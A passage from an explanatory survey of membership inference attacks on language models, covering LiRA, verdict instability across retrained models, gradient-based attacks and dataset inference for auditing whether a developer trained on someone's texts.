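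GSM8K's rigid format may also matter. In the two-curve model, an attack's success depends on the trace divided by the spread of the scores, and problems written to one pattern should differ less in difficulty than web pages do. The AUC of 0.88 on GSM8K corresponds to a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations between members and non-members, and the AUC of 0.61 on Stack Exchange to about 0.4. If the traces were equally strong, GSM8K scores would have to vary only about a quarter as much as Stack Exchange scores to produce this difference. The uniform format could plausibly account for some of it, though perhaps not all.

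Whether rewritten copies explain the result is an open question. Researchers could answer much of it by searching OLMo 2's training data for near-copies of each member and checking whether the attacks still succeed on problems without near-copies.

### What the word-count check can miss

The main advantage of a random split is that it balances every property of the texts, including those nobody has thought of. Shi and colleagues matched the texts by hand, so they could balance only the properties they measured. They chose members with the same word frequencies as the non-members, so we should expect a classifier that counts words to fail even if the two groups differ in other ways.

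The overlap filter is the most likely source of a difference between members and non-members that word counts miss. Shi and colleagues applied it only to non-members, so members could share any amount of wording with other training documents. Two web pages might use the same words equally often, but one contains a stock cookie notice found on thousands of sites, while the other scatters the notice's words through original sentences. A word-count classifier can't distinguish the pages, but a language model predicts the notice easily and gives the first page a lower loss. If members contain more of these stock passages, that will explain part of the attacks' success.

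The filter removed every candidate from two of the sources that Shi and colleagues had hoped to use, a set of scientific papers and a set of mathematical proofs and code. The candidates that remained in other sources may be unusual. Meeus and colleagues' results on the Pile show how strong this effect can be, although they tested a stricter rule, based on shorter sequences, and didn't match the words afterwards.

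With quality-boundary sampling, every member web page passed the quality classifier and every non-member page failed it, so anyone who ran that classifier on the full pages could in principle separate the two groups perfectly without using OLMo 2. Their scores are so close, however, that the difference probably has almost no effect on the model's loss. A bigger drawback is that the member pages only just passed the classifier, and attacks may do better or worse on more typical pages.

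Shi and colleagues could also filter the members by their overlap with the rest of the training data, ignoring copies of the member itself. They could then run the attacks on a model trained on neither group, where any AUC clearly above 0.5 would have to come from differences between the two groups' texts. Until these tests are run, the pre-training average of 0.55 is best read as an upper estimate of what the attacks detect. CheckMIABench, which relies on chance to match the two groups and filters neither, found a weaker signal.

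### What changes without matching

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of their matching by removing it from seven of the nine test sets. They kept the non-members and replaced the members with random training texts, controlling only the number of texts and their total length. Each attack's AUC changed significantly on three to six of the seven sets.

The largest change in AUC was 0.42, on mathematical web pages, for EM-MIA, an attack based on a statistical method called expectation maximisation. On those pages, the AUC of the plain loss attack rose by 0.29 and that of zlib fell by 0.31. Both versions used the same model and non-members, so these changes came from the choice of members alone.

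Date gaps usually raise an attack's measured success, but the zlib result shows that a mismatch can also lower it. If the members happen to be harder to predict than the non-members, this difference can hide a real effect of training on them. A low AUC on an unmatched test set is therefore no more trustworthy than a high one.

### Results across thousands of test sets

Even on random splits, the choice of texts makes some difference. Chen, Han and Miyao tested each method 4,860 times on Pythia and mostly got AUCs of 0.50 to 0.52. They got similar results when they ran most of the same methods another 900 times each on OLMo models with up to 13 billion parameters. ReCaLL reached an AUC of 0.923 on one OLMo test set, but only 19 of its 900 results exceeded 0.55.

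They also compared three ways of choosing the texts. The first cut documents to a fixed range of lengths, as Duan and colleagues did. The second used only complete documents whose length fell within that range. The third grouped complete documents by how long they were compared with others from the same source, so a forum post and a longer court opinion could both count as long. Attacks did worst on the cut documents and best with the third method. Duan and colleagues' limit of 200 words may therefore make the attacks look slightly weaker than they are on complete documents.

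Attacks generally did better on longer texts. Chen, Han and Miyao measured this with a rank correlation between length and AUC, which is 1 if the AUC always rises with length and 0 if there is no tendency either way. On Pythia, averaged over the researchers' different ways of choosing texts, the correlation was 0.56 for Min-K%++ but only 0.17 to 0.29 for most other methods that use the model's probabilities. More tokens give an attack more evidence, but a longer document still has only one overall level of difficulty, so the noise from that difficulty doesn't average out.

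They found the opposite tendency for shared wording, with a lower AUC when members and non-members had more seven-word sequences in common. The correlation was −0.48 for Min-K%++ and −0.19 on average. Chen, Han and Miyao take this as a sign that the attacks partly detect differences in wording between the two groups, which can arise by chance when a test set has as few as 100 texts of each kind. This may explain some of the unusually high results for Min-K%++, which had more such results than any other method.

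A better score might not solve the problem. Chen, Han and Miyao also trained a classifier directly on the models' internal states, averaged over each text. It was 70% to 100% accurate on sets where ordinary attacks work, such as WikiMIA, but did about as well as guessing on scientific papers, biomedical papers and web pages from the Pile. Members and non-members in those sets were hard to separate inside the model too, at least with this classifier. In the larger models, the middle layers separated the groups somewhat better than the final layer, which most attacks rely on, so attacks that use the middle layers may do slightly better.

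### The same attacks on three test sets

Duan and colleagues' Wikipedia experiments allow a direct comparison of test sets because the target is always the largest deduplicated Pythia model and only the non-members change. The non-members are the newer articles, the held-out pages that passed the strict overlap filter, or ordinary held-out pages.

The choice of test set also affects an attack's false positive rate at a given threshold. Duan and colleagues chose thresholds at which each attack wrongly flagged 1% of the newer articles, then applied them to the ordinary held-out pages. The loss attack wrongly flagged 9.8% of those pages, Min-K% 10.3%, zlib 7.9% and the reference attack 7.5%. An auditor who set a threshold using recent articles would therefore wrongly flag about eight to ten times as many older ones as expected.

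The ranking of the attacks also changes. The reference attack is the best on all three sets, but the second-best is Min-K% on the date-shifted set, the plain loss on the filtered set and zlib on the matched set.

| Attack | Date-shifted non-members | Filtered non-members | Matched non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.680 | 0.666 | 0.516 |
| Reference model | 0.796 | 0.677 | 0.579 |
| Min-K% | 0.719 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
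| Zlib | 0.607 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.626 | 0.612 | 0.520 |

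## What the strongest attacks achieve and how stable their verdicts are

Most of the attacks in those tests use little compute. They run the finished model a few times and estimate indirectly how well it would have predicted the text without training on it. Their AUCs near 0.5 could mean that these estimates are poor, or that the model retains too little about a single text for any attack to detect. Researchers can separate the two explanations by running an attack that needs more compute than almost any real attacker has. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models to run such an attack in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*.

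### How the likelihood ratio attack works

In the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues, the attacker trains models on data that excludes the text and measures how they treat it, instead of guessing.

1. The attacker gathers a large pool of texts similar to the target's training data, including the text in question.
2. They train many reference models in the same way as the target, each on a random half of the pool. About half of these models therefore train on the text.
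3. They compute the text's loss under every reference model. They fit one bell curve to the losses from models that trained on the text, and another to the losses from models that didn't.
4. They compute the text's loss under the target model and compare the heights of the two curves at that loss.

The membership score is the ratio of the heights:

Λ(x) = p_in(loss_target(x)) / p_out(loss_target(x))

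Here p_in is the curve for models that trained on the text, and p_out is the curve for models that did not. A ratio above 1 suggests membership. The attacker turns the ratio into a verdict by picking a threshold that wrongly flags only a chosen share of known non-members.

Suppose an attacker tests a letter with eight reference models and gets these invented losses.

| Reference models | Losses on the letter | Average | Standard deviation |
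|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the letter | 2.23, 2.29, 2.31, 2.37 | 2.30 | 0.05 |
| Not trained on the letter | 2.33, 2.39, 2.41, 2.47 | 2.40 | 0.05 |

The target's loss on the letter is 2.31. That is 0.2 standard deviations above the first average and 1.8 below the second, so the ratio is e^(−0.2²/2) / e^(−1.8²/2), or about 5. If the odds of membership were even beforehand, they are now about five to one. A loss of 2.35 would have given a ratio of 1, and a loss of 2.42 a ratio of 0.06.

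The gap between the two averages, 0.10, estimates the letter's trace. LiRA compares each text only with itself, so the result doesn't depend on whether the letter is harder to predict than other texts. The only remaining noise is the variation between training runs.

Carlini and colleagues argue that the attack is close to optimal because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more members at the same false positive rate. This guarantee holds only if the curves are accurate and the loss is the attacker's only evidence.

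A version that needs less compute uses only reference models that didn't train on the text, so the attacker doesn't have to train new ones for every text. It is much weaker. On overfitted image classifiers, Jebreel and colleagues got an AUC of 0.765 with the full attack and 0.556 with this version.

### Results on models of up to a billion parameters

Hayes and colleagues attacked models built like GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on web text from C4. In their main experiment, each model made one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, following the "Chinchilla" rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computation. The largest model trained on about 50 million texts, while earlier studies of this kind had used fewer than 100,000.

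The study first tested how many reference models LiRA needs. Going from 8 to 64 models trained on the text raised the AUC by 7.6%, but going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%. The study settled on 128 reference models in total, about half of them trained on any given text. RMIA, another strong attack, also compares the text with many other texts. It did better than LiRA with a handful of reference models, but with 64 trained on the text it reached an AUC of 0.658, compared with 0.678 for LiRA.

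| Parameters | AUC of LiRA after one epoch |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

These results suggest that both explanations are partly right. The best low-compute attack on the largest deduplicated Pythia model had an AUC of 0.558 on the whole Pile, although that model had trained on a similar number of tokens per parameter. The comparison is rough because the data and texts differ, but low-compute attacks probably miss some of the signal. But even with 128 custom-built models and full knowledge of the training method, LiRA never reached an AUC of 0.7 under these conditions.

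The attack's most confident verdicts were also often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores against the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. Half of all the candidates were members, so a random 1,000 would have included about 500. One likely reason is that a bell curve fitted to about 64 losses is least accurate at its far ends, where the most extreme ratios come from.

### Model size, repetition and the amount of data

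Hayes and colleagues expected LiRA to do about equally well at every model size, because the training data grew in proportion to model size. They suggest that random differences between training runs may explain the drop at 489 million parameters, or that a different rule for choosing the amount of data would give steadier results.

Training settings can also change the result substantially. The attack on the 140-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.678 after one epoch in the main experiment, but 0.573 after the first epoch of a ten-epoch run. Hayes and colleagues attribute this gap to variation between runs and very different learning rates. The gap is about two-thirds as large as the one between the best and worst results in the table, so the table is weak evidence that billion-parameter models are safer than smaller ones. When every model trained on the same 8.3 million texts, larger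 models were consistently easier to attack.

Repeating the training data had a clearer effect, as in Duan and colleagues' experiment with multiple epochs. Over the ten-epoch run, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797. With only about 500,000 training texts, it rose from 0.604 after one epoch to 0.864 after two and 0.944 after three, and was close to 1 after 13. For the 44-million-parameter model, two passes over half the data gave an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one pass over all of it, although both used the same total number of training tokens.

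A higher AUC didn't always mean more members identified with confidence. At very low false positive rates, LiRA sometimes identified fewer of them after later epochs than after earlier ones.

Training on fewer texts, without repeating them, made the attack more successful only down to about 1 million texts. For a model with 140 million parameters trained for one epoch, the AUC peaked there at 0.753 and was below 0.7 for both the smallest dataset (50,000 texts) and the largest (10 million). A model that makes one pass over 50,000 texts takes very few training steps, so it may not have learned much about any of them. Removing near-duplicates from C4 barely changed the AUC (0.683 before and 0.680 after), but it removed only about 4% of the dataset.

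### Training the same model 127 times

An AUC averages over many texts, so it doesn't show how reliable the verdict an owner gets on a single document is. Hayes and colleagues therefore tested whether LiRA would give the same verdict on a text if the developer trained the model again.

They trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same 524,288 texts, changing only the random seed that set the order of the texts. They attacked every copy with the same 128 reference models and chose a separate threshold for each copy, as an attacker with only that copy would. Each text therefore received 127 verdicts, which would all agree if they depended only on the training data.

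The flip rate measures how often they disagree. If B₁ of the B copies give the verdict "member" and B₀ give "non-member", then

flip(x) = 2 · B₁ · B₀ / (B · (B − 1))

A text's flip rate is the chance that two different copies, picked at random, give different verdicts on it. The rate is 0 when all the copies agree, 0.10 when they split 120 to 7, and 0.50 when they split 64 to 63.

Hayes and colleagues count a text's verdicts as indistinguishable from a coin flip if a standard statistical test can't rule out a fair coin at the 5% level. With 127 copies, the text must receive between 52 and 75 "member" verdicts. Some texts in this range may have a true rate somewhat above or below 50%. Hayes and colleagues also report texts with a flip rate of at least 0.4, which corresponds to between 35 and 92 "member" verdicts.

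| False positive rate | Members caught, on average | Members with coin-flip verdicts | Members with a flip rate of at least 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 18.1% | 12.6% | 29.2% |
| 2% | 23.5% | 18.4% | 39.8% |
| 10% | 43.5% | 33.4% | 70.6% |

Meanwhile, the AUC barely changed from copy to copy. It averaged 0.752, with a standard deviation of 0.007.

The average stays steady because so many texts contribute to it. At a 2% false positive rate, about 96,500 members had coin-flip verdicts. If each verdict were an independent coin toss, each copy would flag about 48,000 of them, give or take 155. That variation is 0.03% of all members, so the true positive rate would barely change even though each copy would flag a different set. The actual rate varied by 1.4 percentage points, probably because some copies were easier to attack than others.

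Verdicts flip partly because changing the seed changes when in training the model sees a text. In a related experiment with the 140-million-parameter model, texts seen late in training were easier to detect, so a text that one copy sees late and another sees early may be detectable only in the first. The threshold also shifts slightly from copy to copy, which changes the verdict on texts that score close to it.

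Verdicts on non-members were much steadier. At a 2% false positive rate, only 0.03% of non-members had coin-flip verdicts, largely because a threshold set to flag 2% of them can't flag many of them half the time.

### What is a coin-flip verdict worth?

Hayes and colleagues say that a correct "member" verdict on such a text is luck, not reliable evidence, but that may be too pessimistic. In the letter example, a false positive rate of 2% puts the threshold at a loss of about 2.30, roughly two standard deviations below the non-member average. If the target had trained on the letter, the letter's loss would fall below 2.30 about half the time, so the verdict would be close to a coin flip even though the trace is twice as large as the noise between runs. A text with no trace would get a "member" verdict only 2% of the time and would therefore count as stable.

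A "member" verdict on the letter would therefore multiply the odds of membership by 0.5/0.02, or 25. A "non-member" verdict would roughly halve them, because the attack misses the letter half the time when the model has trained on it. On this view, flips mainly make negative verdicts uninformative.

The calculation assumes that the attack wrongly flags this particular letter 2% of the time, but 2% is an average over all non-members, and some texts may be flagged far more often. The retraining experiment can't identify those texts, because the same texts were members in all 127 copies. Researchers would need to train a second set of copies without the member texts and count the "member" verdicts again.

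An attacker with only one target model can't tell whether a positive verdict is stable. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, texts with coin-flip verdicts made up 15% of the members that LiRA caught in a typical copy, and texts with a flip rate of at least 0.4 made up 42%. At a false positive rate of 1%, Hayes and colleagues could not find a clear example of a member that the attack caught in nearly every copy of the 302-million-parameter model. With the 140-million-parameter model, an advertisement for personal trainers came close.

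These copies were trained on about a thirtieth of the data that the Chinchilla rule recommends, which should make traces stronger than usual, so the exact flip rates may not apply to models trained on standard amounts. For a 140-million-parameter model trained on roughly the standard amount, Hayes and colleagues converted each ratio into a probability of membership. The average for members was 0.543, where 0.5 means no evidence either way. For a given member, the probability typically varied by 0.14 between models, over three times the difference between that average and 0.5.

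### The same attack on well-trained image classifiers

Jebreel and colleagues found similar instability in image classifiers. They also tested how much LiRA's reported success depends on attacking overfitted models. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. The loss ratio is the average loss on new images divided by the average loss on training images.

| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Loss ratio | AUC | Members caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
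|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA experiments | 93.6% | 71 | 0.765 | 10.3% |
| With more precautions against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 0.658 | 2.7% |
| Also starting from a pre-trained model | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.566 | 0.5% |

The precautions included randomly altering the training images and switching off some of the network's connections during training. They made the classifier slightly more accurate and the attack much weaker. Across 41 combinations of data and training method, models with higher loss ratios were generally easier to attack. A language model after one epoch predicts new text almost as well as its training text, so it is more like the models in the last two rows than the one in the first.

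To test reproducibility, they repeated the whole attack 12 times with different seeds, including training the reference models. In each run, they trained 256 classifiers, attacked each one at a target false positive rate of 0.001%, and listed every image that the attack correctly flagged at least once. On average, two lists shared about half of their combined images. Over all 12 runs, 4,833 images appeared on at least one list, but only 367 appeared on every list.

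The underlying scores were more consistent. Jebreel and colleagues ranked all 50,000 images by how strongly LiRA separated models trained on each image from models that were not, and the rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.83. An image that dropped out of the top 1% usually stayed in the top 3%. They conclude that LiRA is better at ranking examples by risk than at picking out a few with certainty. This fits the letter example, in which an informative score still produces an unstable verdict because it lies near the threshold.

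Such a ranking requires training many models, some with each example and some without it. It can help a developer decide which records to protect, but someone with only one document and one finished model can't produce it.

### An attacker with gradients and known members

LiRA uses only the loss, so an attack that uses the model's internals might detect membership better. In *Pandora's White-Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the model's weights and a sample of texts known to be members or non-members.

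For each text, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which has one number for each of the model's weights. These are too many to learn from directly, so the attacker summarises each layer's gradient by three measures of its size: the sum of the absolute values, the square root of the sum of squares, and the largest absolute value. For a layer with only two weights and a gradient of (3, −4), these are 7, 5 and 4. The attacker does the same for the gradient with respect to the model's numerical representation of the input. This gives about 450 numbers per text for the smallest Pythia model and 1,170 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A logistic regression or small neural network then learns which patterns indicate membership from texts whose membership is known.

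The attacker had 10,000 known members and 10,000 known non-members from the Pile, though 1,000 were enough for good results. The AUCs were above 0.7. Against the 1-billion-parameter model, the neural network identified 22% of members at a false positive rate of 0.5%, while the plain loss attack identified 0.25%. If these figures reflect training alone, a positive verdict multiplies the odds of membership by 44, far more than any low-compute attack on pre-training data has achieved on a random split.

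There is some reason to doubt that they do. In the Pandora experiments, Wang and colleagues also tested a weaker version of the attack that doesn't need the model's weights. It reconstructs part of the gradient from the model's raw output scores, with a technique for stealing a model's final layer. This weaker attack had an AUC of 0.674 on a model with 70 million parameters, 0.694 on one with 1 billion and 0.690 on one with 6.9 billion.

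Memorisation should increase over that range, so the attack may be detecting something else, as with GitHub code. With 20,000 labelled examples, a classifier can learn any consistent difference between the two groups, including small differences in how researchers cut or prepared the texts. Training a blind classifier on the same texts could test for this. Chen, Han and Miyao's classifier, which used the models' internal states rather than gradients, did no better than guessing on several sources from the Pile.

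SAFR AI Lab's own summary, *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, suggests a court could use the attack to audit a developer. The developer would hand over the model's weights and as few as 1,000 training examples instead of the whole training set. The court would also need comparable non-members, and it would have to trust that the developer chose the examples at random. A developer willing to cooperate this far could also let an independent expert search the training data for the document, which would show directly whether it was included.

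### Detecting a text is different from extracting it

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between a text's membership score and how easily the model would reproduce it, although researchers often treat a successful membership attack as a sign of memorisation. They tested this on the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members for the 140-million-parameter model. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. The highest probability was 0.0067, and for most texts it was below 10⁻⁴³.

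Membership inference depends on how much training changed the loss, whereas extraction depends on how low the loss is. Suppose training on a 50-token passage lowers a model's average loss per token from 3.0 to 2.9. LiRA might easily detect that difference, but the probability of reproducing the passage rises only from e⁻¹⁵⁰ to e⁻¹⁴⁵, and both are practically zero.

Membership scores and extraction may still be related despite the lack of correlation, because this small model could reproduce almost nothing after one epoch, which left little variation in extraction to predict. Repeated training on a text makes both membership inference and extraction more successful, but at different rates. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 texts from the Pile's validation set. SAFR AI Lab reports that after one epoch, comparing the loss before and after fine-tuning identified members with AUCs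 of 0.94 to 0.99. To test extraction, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens, generated 20 continuations, and used the same comparison to choose one. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the chosen continuation exactly matched the next 50 tokens for the following shares of texts.

| Epochs of fine-tuning | Texts extracted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 7.8% |
| 3 | 59.2% |
| 4 | 89.8% |

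A membership attack can therefore succeed well before a model can reproduce the text. This makes it a more sensitive test of whether training on the text affected the model at all, but a poor predictor of whether the model will output the text to users.

Membership scores can also fail to distinguish training text from a model's own output. Wang and colleagues took passages from Pythia's training data and mixed each true ending with 20 endings generated by the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Their two gradient classifiers picked out the true ending 15% and 22% of the time, compared with about 5% for guessing. When they retrained the classifiers to distinguish training text from generated text, their success rates rose to 90% and 88%. The original classifiers had learned to separate training text from other human writing, and the model's own output differs from both.

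### Do these limits apply to larger models?

Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve in the same setting. Current commercial models have far more than 1 billion parameters, and there are arguments for and against extending the bound to them.

Larger models should be harder to attack because current ones train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which should weaken the trace of each text. A real attacker would also know less about the training data and method than Hayes and colleagues did, so the attacker's reference models would imitate the target less well.

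However, larger models retain more when the amount of data stays the same. Developers also repeat some of their best data, such as the school mathematics problems in OLMo 2, and we can infer little about repeated texts from a limit on the average text after one epoch.

LiRA may not be the strongest attack. When Hayes and colleagues used the model's average raw output scores instead of the loss, the AUC fell from 0.678 to 0.576, so the choice of measurement matters a lot. A measurement that keeps more detail, such as the loss on each token, might do better than the average loss. The Neyman–Pearson argument doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to the measurement the attacker chose.

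The uneven results across model sizes make it difficult to extrapolate to larger models, and a direct test would take far more computation. Training computation grows roughly with a model's parameters multiplied by its training tokens, so one reference model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take nearly 6,000 times as much as the largest in the study. Running LiRA in the same way would require 128 such reference models.

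## When many documents succeed and what counts as proof

An attack that barely beats guessing on a single article can still give a newspaper with thousands of articles some evidence about whether a developer trained on its archive. If the developer used the whole archive, every article's score shifts slightly towards membership. Averaging the scores keeps this shift and cancels much of the variation between articles.

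### Why averaging helps

In the two-curve model, the average member scores d standard deviations above the average non-member. If the owner averages n independent scores, the shift stays the same but the noise shrinks by a factor of √n, so

separation = d · √n

Suppose the owner knows how comparable non-members score on average and accepts a 5% chance of a false accusation. They accuse the developer if the collection's average lies more than 1.645 standard errors above the non-member average. To detect real training 80% of the time, they need a separation 0.842 larger than that, which requires

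n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

For an attack with an AUC of 0.52, d is 0.071 and n, the number of texts the owner needs, is about 1,230. That number falls to about 200 at an AUC of 0.55 and rises to about 4,900 at 0.51.

An owner who has to estimate the non-member average from an equally large comparison set needs twice as many texts in each set, because the estimate adds noise. The owner also needs more texts if the developer used only some of the collection. If the developer used half of it, the average shift is half as large and the owner needs four times as many.

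### A small bias grows at the same rate

The owner's texts may also be slightly easier to predict than the comparison texts for reasons unrelated to training. Averaging doesn't cancel this bias, because the bias pushes every comparison in the same direction. If the bias is b standard deviations, the separation becomes (d + b) · √n.

The table compares two cases under the same 5% test. In one, the developer trained on the texts and there is no bias. In the other, the developer trained on none of them, but a bias alone gives the attack an AUC of 0.51.

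| Number of texts | Correct accusations (trained, AUC 0.52) | False accusations (not trained, bias worth 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 17% | 10% |
| 1,230 | 80% | 34% |
| 5,000 | Over 99.9% | 81% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 97% |

A tiny p-value shows that chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two sets of texts, but not whether training or bias caused it. Collecting more texts lowers the p-value in either case.

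### Dataset inference

*LLM Dataset Inference*, by Maini, Jia and colleagues, turns this kind of averaging into a procedure for settling disputes. Its example is a writer who suspects that a developer trained a model on their books.

1. The writer supplies a suspect set, such as passages from the published books, and a comparison set from the same source that the developer can't have had, such as unpublished drafts. A trusted third party divides each set into parts A and B.
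2. The third party, who can see the model's loss, computes 52 membership scores for every text in both A parts. The scores include the loss, Min-K%, zlib and comparisons with altered copies and reference models.
3. They fit a linear regression to tell the suspect texts (labelled 0) from the comparison texts (labelled 1). It learns which scores are useful for this kind of writing.
4. They apply the fitted regression to the B parts and run a t-test, which asks whether the suspect texts' average is lower than chance would explain.

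Step 4 needs new texts because a regression with 52 inputs will always find some difference in the texts it was fitted to. The third party repeats the whole test with ten random divisions into A and B and combines the p-values:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

The combined value is small only if all ten values are small. Ten values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, just under the threshold of 0.1, while ten values of 0.2 combine to 0.89.

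Maini and colleagues tested the procedure on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and 20 sources from the Pile. They compared 1,000 training texts with 1,000 validation texts from each source. The combined p-value was below 0.001 for 19 sources and 0.01 for the remaining source, biomedical papers. When they compared two halves of the validation set, the p-values ranged from 0.58 to 1.00, so there were no false positives. For more than half of the sources, about 100 texts were enough. The test also worked better on larger models and on models trained on data with duplicates, as we would expect if it detects memorisation.

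The check for false accusations was weaker than the main test. It used only 500 texts on each side, so it was less likely to detect a small bias. Both sides also came from the validation set, so the check couldn't reveal a difference between the training and validation texts that existed before training. The result also depended on how the researchers handled outliers. They tried five other ways of handling them, which produced four false accusations in total, on books and patents.

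The p-values are also surprisingly small. Many are around 10⁻³⁰, which with 1,000 texts on each side implies a per-text AUC of roughly 0.64. Single attacks mostly score much lower on matched Pythia test sets. A learned combination of 52 scores may be stronger, or the regression may partly pick up small differences between the splits. A classifier trained on the text alone would help separate these explanations, but it would have to detect very slight differences.

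### When an author's own writing doesn't match

The comparison set has to resemble the suspect set very closely. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) tested a seemingly ideal case. They shuffled 1,400 posts by one blogger and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them. They then ran dataset inference on posts the model had not trained on, using other unused posts as the comparison set.

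The experiment had five versions, which took 5 to 25 passages from each post. In all five, the test falsely indicated that the model had trained on the posts. With five passages per post, a classifier given only the text had an AUC of just 0.52, but the test's p-value was 0.002.

Zhao and colleagues explain that each post has its own topic and vocabulary, so two random groups of posts differ slightly. The test also appears to count passages from the same post as independent evidence. If each post supplies m passages whose scores have a correlation of ρ, n passages are worth only

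n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 passages, 25 per post and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 290. A t-test that assumes 1,000 underestimates the noise and mistakes ordinary differences between posts for signs of training. A dishonest owner could exploit the same weakness by choosing a comparison set that the model finds harder to predict.

### Does a long document count as many texts?

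The same formula applies when an owner tests one long document. If the scores of its passages have correlation ρ, the document provides no more evidence than 1/ρ independent texts, however long it is. With a correlation of 0.3 and a passage-level AUC of 0.55, the AUC for the whole document cannot exceed about 0.59.

In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) measured how well attacks work on texts of different lengths, using the Pile's random splits. They combined ten membership scores into one for each passage, with weights learned from 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members. They then compared the scores of all the passages in a document or collection with those of known non-members. The table gives the AUC for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model.

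| What the attacker tests | Scientific papers | Hacker News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.507 |
| Paragraph (up to 2,048 tokens) | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.523 |
| Document | 0.697 | 0.513 | 0.560 |
| Collection of 500 documents | 0.943 | 0.709 | 0.844 |

The collection results are close to what the square-root rule predicts. If each document contributed one independent paragraph, 500 documents would give AUCs of 0.94, 0.73 and 0.90. The rule implies no fixed minimum paragraph-level AUC for averaging to work, although Puerto and colleagues say the AUC must exceed 0.51. Under the rule, an attack with a lower AUC needs more documents and a less biased comparison set.

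Results for single documents are less consistent. The scientific papers average about 14,000 tokens, and their AUC of 0.697 is at least as high as we would expect from independent paragraphs. But when Puerto and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model further for four epochs, the AUC was 0.587 for a paragraph of a scientific paper and 0.582 for a whole paper. Collections of 500 papers reached an AUC of 1.0 in the same experiment. So a long document sometimes provides as much evidence as many short texts, but an owner can't rely on this.

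Some of these numbers are also very uncertain. The Hacker News result of 0.709 has a standard deviation of 0.34 across five runs. Puerto and colleagues had only a few thousand non-member documents for each source, so they built 1,000 overlapping collections from the same documents. Any chance difference between the member and non-member documents affects all the collections. With 2,000 documents of each kind, such a difference could easily move a useless attack's AUC from 0.5 to about 0.3 or 0.7. Another of their tables lists sentence-level AUCs of 0.865 for GitHub code and 0.931 for web pages. These are probably errors, since the paragraph-level AUCs for the same sources and model are at most 0.5.

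Averaging helps more after fine-tuning, where each text affects the model more. Puerto and colleagues attacked Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, after it was fine-tuned to answer questions with step-by-step reasoning. Their attack's AUC was 0.793 for a single question and 0.993 for groups of 20.

### Replacing the comparison set with synthetic text

Few writers keep unpublished work that matches their published work, so Zhao and colleagues generate a comparison set. They cut a writer's documents into passages of at most 64 tokens and fine-tune Llama 3 8B on some of them. They split each remaining passage in two and have the fine-tuned model write a new ending for the first half. The original endings form the suspect set, and the generated ones form the comparison set.

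This works much better than asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the passages. A small classifier could tell GPT-4's paraphrases from the originals with an AUC of 0.990, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". The classifier's AUC for the generated endings was 0.522.

Even that small difference can cause a false accusation, so Zhao and colleagues add a second step. They train two classifiers to separate real endings from generated ones. The first uses only the text, and the second also uses the target model's membership scores. If the second classifier does significantly better, they conclude that the target model trained on the real text.

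On Pythia with 1 billion parameters and 16 sources from the Pile, the p-values were at most 0.04 for training texts and at least 0.06 for held-out texts, so every classification was correct at a threshold of 0.05. But the held-out texts from four sources had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, although the paper says that all held-out p-values exceeded 0.1. At the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used, these texts would have been wrongly identified as training data.

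The method assumes that membership scores can improve the second classifier only if the target trained on the text. That assumption is doubtful because the scores also depend on the text itself. A language model with a billion parameters may assign higher probability to generated endings than to human ones because of patterns that a small classifier trained on 2,000 examples misses. The scores would then improve the second classifier even if the target had never trained on the author's work.

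*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested both versions of dataset inference under less favourable conditions. It also tested CoDeC, which measures how often a model predicts a text less well after seeing another example from the same dataset. Across 25 models, only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct.

Dataset inference with real comparison texts gave 28 correct verdicts out of 32 on the Pile's random splits. It failed on standard benchmarks, where the researchers compared each benchmark's training questions with its test questions. It correctly detected that OLMo 2 had trained on GSM8K's training questions, but at all three model sizes it also flagged those of MMLU and DROP, which OLMo 2 hadn't trained on. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that these false detections arose because a benchmark's training and test questions can differ in difficulty,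 style or construction.

With 2,000 documents per source, the synthetic version got only 12 of 32 verdicts right on the Pile, fewer than the 16 it would have got by always answering "not trained". With so little text to learn from, the generator wrote endings that a text-only classifier could separate from real ones with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90. When Zarzecki and colleagues used the larger generated sets that Zhao and colleagues released, the AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57 and correct verdicts rose to 23. All nine remaining errors were missed members, eight of them on web pages and Stack Exchange posts. The synthetic version therefore seems to need far more text than a typical benchmark or author can supply.

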